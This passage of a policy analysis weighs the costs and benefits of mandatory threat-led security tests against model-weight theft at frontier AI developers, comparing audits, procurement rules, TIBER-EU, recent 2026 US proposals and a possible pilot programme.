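There is little direct evidence that security assessments reduce thefts from AI developers. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies that score well suffer fewer incidents. Until someone does that research, the case for the tests rests on their ability to find attack paths and on developers fixing what they find. A rule that required tests but not repairs would therefore fail this first step.

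### Would something lighter do?

Developers already have some legal duties to protect their weights. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice, under which they define which attackers their security should stop and adopt measures to stop them. METR (2025) wrote a sample company framework, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on security measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on managing security risks.

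California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under the Californian approach, companies design their own risk management because they know the technology best. They disclose the evidence for it, and the government checks their claims.

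The weakness of this approach is that the company largely chooses the standard it has to meet. A developer could follow its own framework perfectly while stating openly, as Anthropic does, that it doesn't protect against foreign intelligence services. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that they fell short.

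#### Audits

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can pay for the audit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), very large developers would also need a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This matters because the verifier can object to a weak framework even if the company follows it fully.

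An audit is cheaper than a threat-led test and covers more controls. Three auditors working for eight weeks at €1,500 a day would cost €180,000, compared with €420,000 for the two providers in a threat-led test. The auditors could check that two-person approval for access to the weights is switched on and that former employees' accounts are closed. They would be less likely to discover that an intruder can use a stolen second account to approve a request at night without anyone noticing.

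Threat-led tests can also complement audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including their information security, at several levels of assurance. A recent threat-led test could be part of the evidence for a higher level, while companies with less dangerous models could be audited at a lower one.

#### Procurement conditions

A government can require better security from its suppliers without passing a new law. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards institute, NIST, to write voluntary security standards for AI developers, which agencies could use when they buy AI systems. They prefer this to mandatory audits because companies could choose protections that suit their own risks.

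Government contracts may be too small to influence the largest developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on rapidly adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million. If all of it had gone to one developer with $50 billion in revenue, it would have made up 0.4% of the total. The developer would probably accept a €1 million test to keep the contract, but might refuse a security measure that delayed its next model. A developer that sells nothing to the government wouldn't be subject to the contract conditions.

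#### TIBER-EU and voluntary help

The ECB's framework is open to any sector, so a country could use it for AI developers and save work on rules and templates. If this halved the regime's running cost of €400,000 a year shown in the table, each of five companies would save €40,000 a year. But each developer would still undergo the same kind of test, so the burden of the test itself would not be lighter.

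It would also need more frequent tests, because three years is too long an interval for most frontier developers, and it would have to require testers to understand AI systems. Most leading developers are American, so a European authority would need American cooperation to test the systems that hold their model weights.

*After Mythos*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, suggests that the National Security Agency (NSA) extend its voluntary partnerships with industry to AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights. The agency could help companies detect threats, perhaps by recognising a foreign group's methods in their network logs. This is a good idea whether or not tests are compulsory. It may catch intruders whom a company would miss, but it doesn't involve searching for attack paths that nobody has used yet.

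The industry holds that established methods are enough. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued before a congressional subcommittee that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that strengthening existing information-sharing channels would be faster than building institutions from scratch. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The argument about practices is sound, but it gives little reason to reject threat-led tests, because Meserole lists red-teaming among the established practices and banks have undergone threat-led tests for years. The argument about institutions concerned information sharing, but it is also a fair warning against creating a new testing authority.

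None of the lighter measures shows whether defenders would notice an intruder secretly trying to reach the model weights. A covert test attack is therefore necessary for developers whose models could do serious harm if stolen. An audit and ordinary penetration tests are probably enough for most other developers under the EU's lower threshold.

### Is the gain worth the burden?

A regime for five companies would cost about €5 million a year in total. If a theft caused €5 billion in damage, the regime would break even by reducing each company's yearly chance of theft by 0.02 percentage points. If that chance is now 1%, the tests would need to prevent only one theft in fifty.

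The case for the tests is weaker if a theft would do less damage. The FRONTIER Act counts a single incident with more than $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic. If a theft caused roughly that much, the tests would have to prevent one theft in ten. The fuller three-year programme described earlier, with resident inspectors and weekly AI tests, would roughly double the reductions needed. If a company's chance of theft is only 0.01% a year, even a perfect test every two years isn't worth its cost when a theft would do €5 billion in damage. An opponent of the tests would have to believe the chance is about that low, which is hard to reconcile with the security reviews of December 2026.

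A €5 billion theft may do less harm than that figure suggests, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months, and a thief who only wanted a hacking tool could wait and download one. But AISI's Zero Energy results showed how much hacking ability one or two releases can add, so stealing a model could still give the thief a dangerous new ability before most defenders had prepared for it. Unreleased models may be even further ahead of open-weight ones.

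The risk is also concentrated in a few developers, so although the overhead per company is high, each test covers much more of the risk than a test in finance would. Testing five developers would cover most of the world's most capable closed models, while testing five of the EU's 200 or so significant financial firms would cover about 2.5% of those firms.

The tests cost little compared with what they protect. Gekker and colleagues say that training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars. For a model that cost €500 million, spending €1 million a year on tests is 0.2% of that amount. On reasonable assumptions, the tests therefore pass the third step for the largest developers, but this depends on the tests working as intended, which is harder with so few companies.

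### Problems of a very small regime

Five companies, each tested every two years, would need 2.5 tests a year. That would occupy fewer than three full-time red-teamers, and the two providers' fees would total about €1 million a year, which three competing providers would have to share. Few would train specialists in AI infrastructure for so little business, so the regime might not by itself relieve the shortage of testers.

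Government teams could avoid this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are so few labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. ARI, a US advocacy group, similarly wants government examiners to start the work and accredited private verifiers to join only once the market can resist capture (ARI 2026). If governments lack the staff, testers who spend most of the year on banks and telecoms companies could also test AI developers.

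#### Capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. The danger is greater with only five companies, because officials deal with the same few people for years and may hope to work for them. The author notes in Ziosi's report show how small the field is. After working on the report, one contributor went to Anthropic, another went to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers went to OpenAI. These moves were disclosed and nothing suggests that they were improper, but a test manager could easily move to a developer too.

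A two-year ban on officials going to work for a tested developer would help prevent capture, although it would make recruitment harder. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report their funding and Congress's audit office to review their independence every year. Threat-led tests also leave less room for favours than a general judgement about safety, since the red team either reached the marker file or didn't. A captured official would have to weaken the test earlier, for example by accepting a narrow scope, so someone outside the authority should review a sample of these earlier decisions.

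#### False assurance

Gekker and colleagues warn that companies often give red teams too few resources and too little freedom, and that the results can create a false sense of security. The danger is greater if a minister or an investor hears only that a developer "completed a government test".

The rule that banks neither pass nor fail their tests is a good start. The authority could also require any public statement about a test to name the class of attacker the testers imitated and the main limits on the red team. Readers would be much less likely to mistake a statement such as "Ten testers imitated a criminal group for twelve weeks and did not attempt physical entry" for proof of security against a foreign state.

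#### Lessons that identify the company

Banerjee and Aarne's plan to share anonymised lessons among the participants would work poorly in a small group. In a pilot with two companies, each would know that any lesson it didn't recognise came from the other. With five, a detail such as the number of cloud providers might identify the source. The Bank of England's published findings come from larger groups, such as the 14 firms in its 2022 report.

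An authority could wait until the company finishes its repairs, then combine the lessons with those from banks and telecoms companies. It could also publish the recommended defence, such as "require a second approver who works in a different team", without describing the attack. Details about one attack path would be useless after the delay, but broad weaknesses such as excessive access tend to last for years. The authority could give urgent technical details to a few security-cleared staff at each developer.

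Companies still have some reason to hide problems from a regime that might reveal them to competitors. The best protection is probably to leave the full report with the tested company, as European supervisors do with banks.

### What the 2026 proposals would check

Several recent US proposals focus mainly on what AI models can do. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for measuring whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The main proposal in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a mandatory evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in its critique of the same name that the centre couldn't block a release, and that developers could release a model if the centre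 missed its deadline.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy AI systems. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan includes mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing of advanced systems (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which courts might apply to careless security, depending on the final wording.

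A spy could copy a model's weights while the model went through all these evaluations. The table compares the proposals that relate more directly to theft with two that focus on models.

| Proposal | Who would do the checking | Covers the developer's own security? | Realistic attack on the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Government, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government, before release | Not in its main evaluation | No |
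| FRONTIER Act | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Yes, through the company's framework | Not required |
| November framework | Federal examiners inside the company | Yes, including theft | Not specified |
| Amodei's outline | Embedded evaluators and outside testers | Yes, in the required risk assessments | Not specified |
| Gekker and colleagues | Red teams that meet a common specification | Yes | Yes |
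| Banerjee and Aarne | Intelligence agencies' teams | Yes | Yes |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that US agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards, like the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would then test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Like resident inspectors, these examiners couldn't measure how long an intruder goes undetected, but they could order a covert test and tell only the control team about it.

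Adding threat-led tests to a wider regime that examines developers anyway would be much cheaper than creating a separate one. The wider regime would already pay for lawyers, rules and secure offices, so the tests would add only two test managers, provider vetting and the threat report, at €630,000 a year. Split among five companies, that is €126,000 each, compared with €450,000 under a separate regime. There is therefore a good case for requiring five developers to be tested under the wider regime, but a weak one for creating a new testing authority.

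The FRONTIER Act could also accommodate the tests. Under the bill, officials would set minimum requirements for the weight-security part of each company's framework, which could perhaps include a threat-led test. If they didn't include one, states might be unable to require one themselves, because the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on auditing and independent verification.

The bill would need one more sentence, exempting authorised tests from incident reporting. It would require developers to report unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident. A red team has permission, so a successful test shouldn't count as one, but a cautious developer might narrow the test to avoid any doubt.

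Gekker and colleagues propose a specification instead of a regime. It would state how many person-years of expert work each class of attacker requires, what budget the red team gets, and whether it may deceive staff, run malware or enter buildings. They rank this idea as the second most cost-effective priority, but "cost" in the ranking includes coordination and difficulty as well as money, so the ranking is weak evidence of the tests' price. Fourteen workshop participants produced the rankings, and seven other experts judged how difficult each idea would be. Irregular, which sells such tests, helped design the interviews and the workshop.

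A specification would still be useful under almost any of the other proposals. An authority could adopt it as a rule, a government buyer could put it in a contract, and a developer could use it to compare bids. It would not bind anyone by itself, so a developer that wanted an easy test could ignore it.

### Starting with a pilot

Banerjee and Aarne would begin with one or two volunteers and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the exercises could become mandatory for developers that have federal contracts above a certain value or are designated as critical infrastructure.

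If all the places were filled, the voluntary phase would cover three to five companies, which may be most frontier developers. A duty in year three would then mainly keep companies from leaving and bring in any that had refused. A developer with neither a large federal contract nor the designation could still stay out.

Volunteers may also be the companies that need the test least. Suppose five developers face yearly theft risks of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. If the two safest volunteer, the pilot covers only 8% of the combined risk. The government could reduce this problem by inviting particular companies and announcing from the start when the tests would become compulsory.

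The paper separates attacks on infrastructure from attempts to tamper with a model's training. It proposes running the tampering exercises on copies of the training systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it. The testers would start with full access and lose some in each later round, which would show how much access an attacker needs. A pilot focused on theft could leave out the tampering exercises and save their cost. But it should use the real network, since a copy wouldn't contain the forgotten accounts and distracted employees that an intruder relies on.

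A pilot could also test whether a security audit, which is less demanding, would be enough. At each company, auditors would first examine the security of the model weights and give the authority a sealed report. The red team would then attack without having seen the report. For two companies, the tests would cost about €2.24 million and the audits €360,000, plus the authority's costs.

If the red teams found serious attack paths that both audits had missed, that would be good evidence for a compulsory test. If the auditors had already listed nearly everything the red teams found, a law could rely mainly on audits and reserve covert attacks for companies where the authority doubts that anyone would notice an intruder. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but a full test takes about a year, so the pilot would produce this evidence before the duty took effect in year three.
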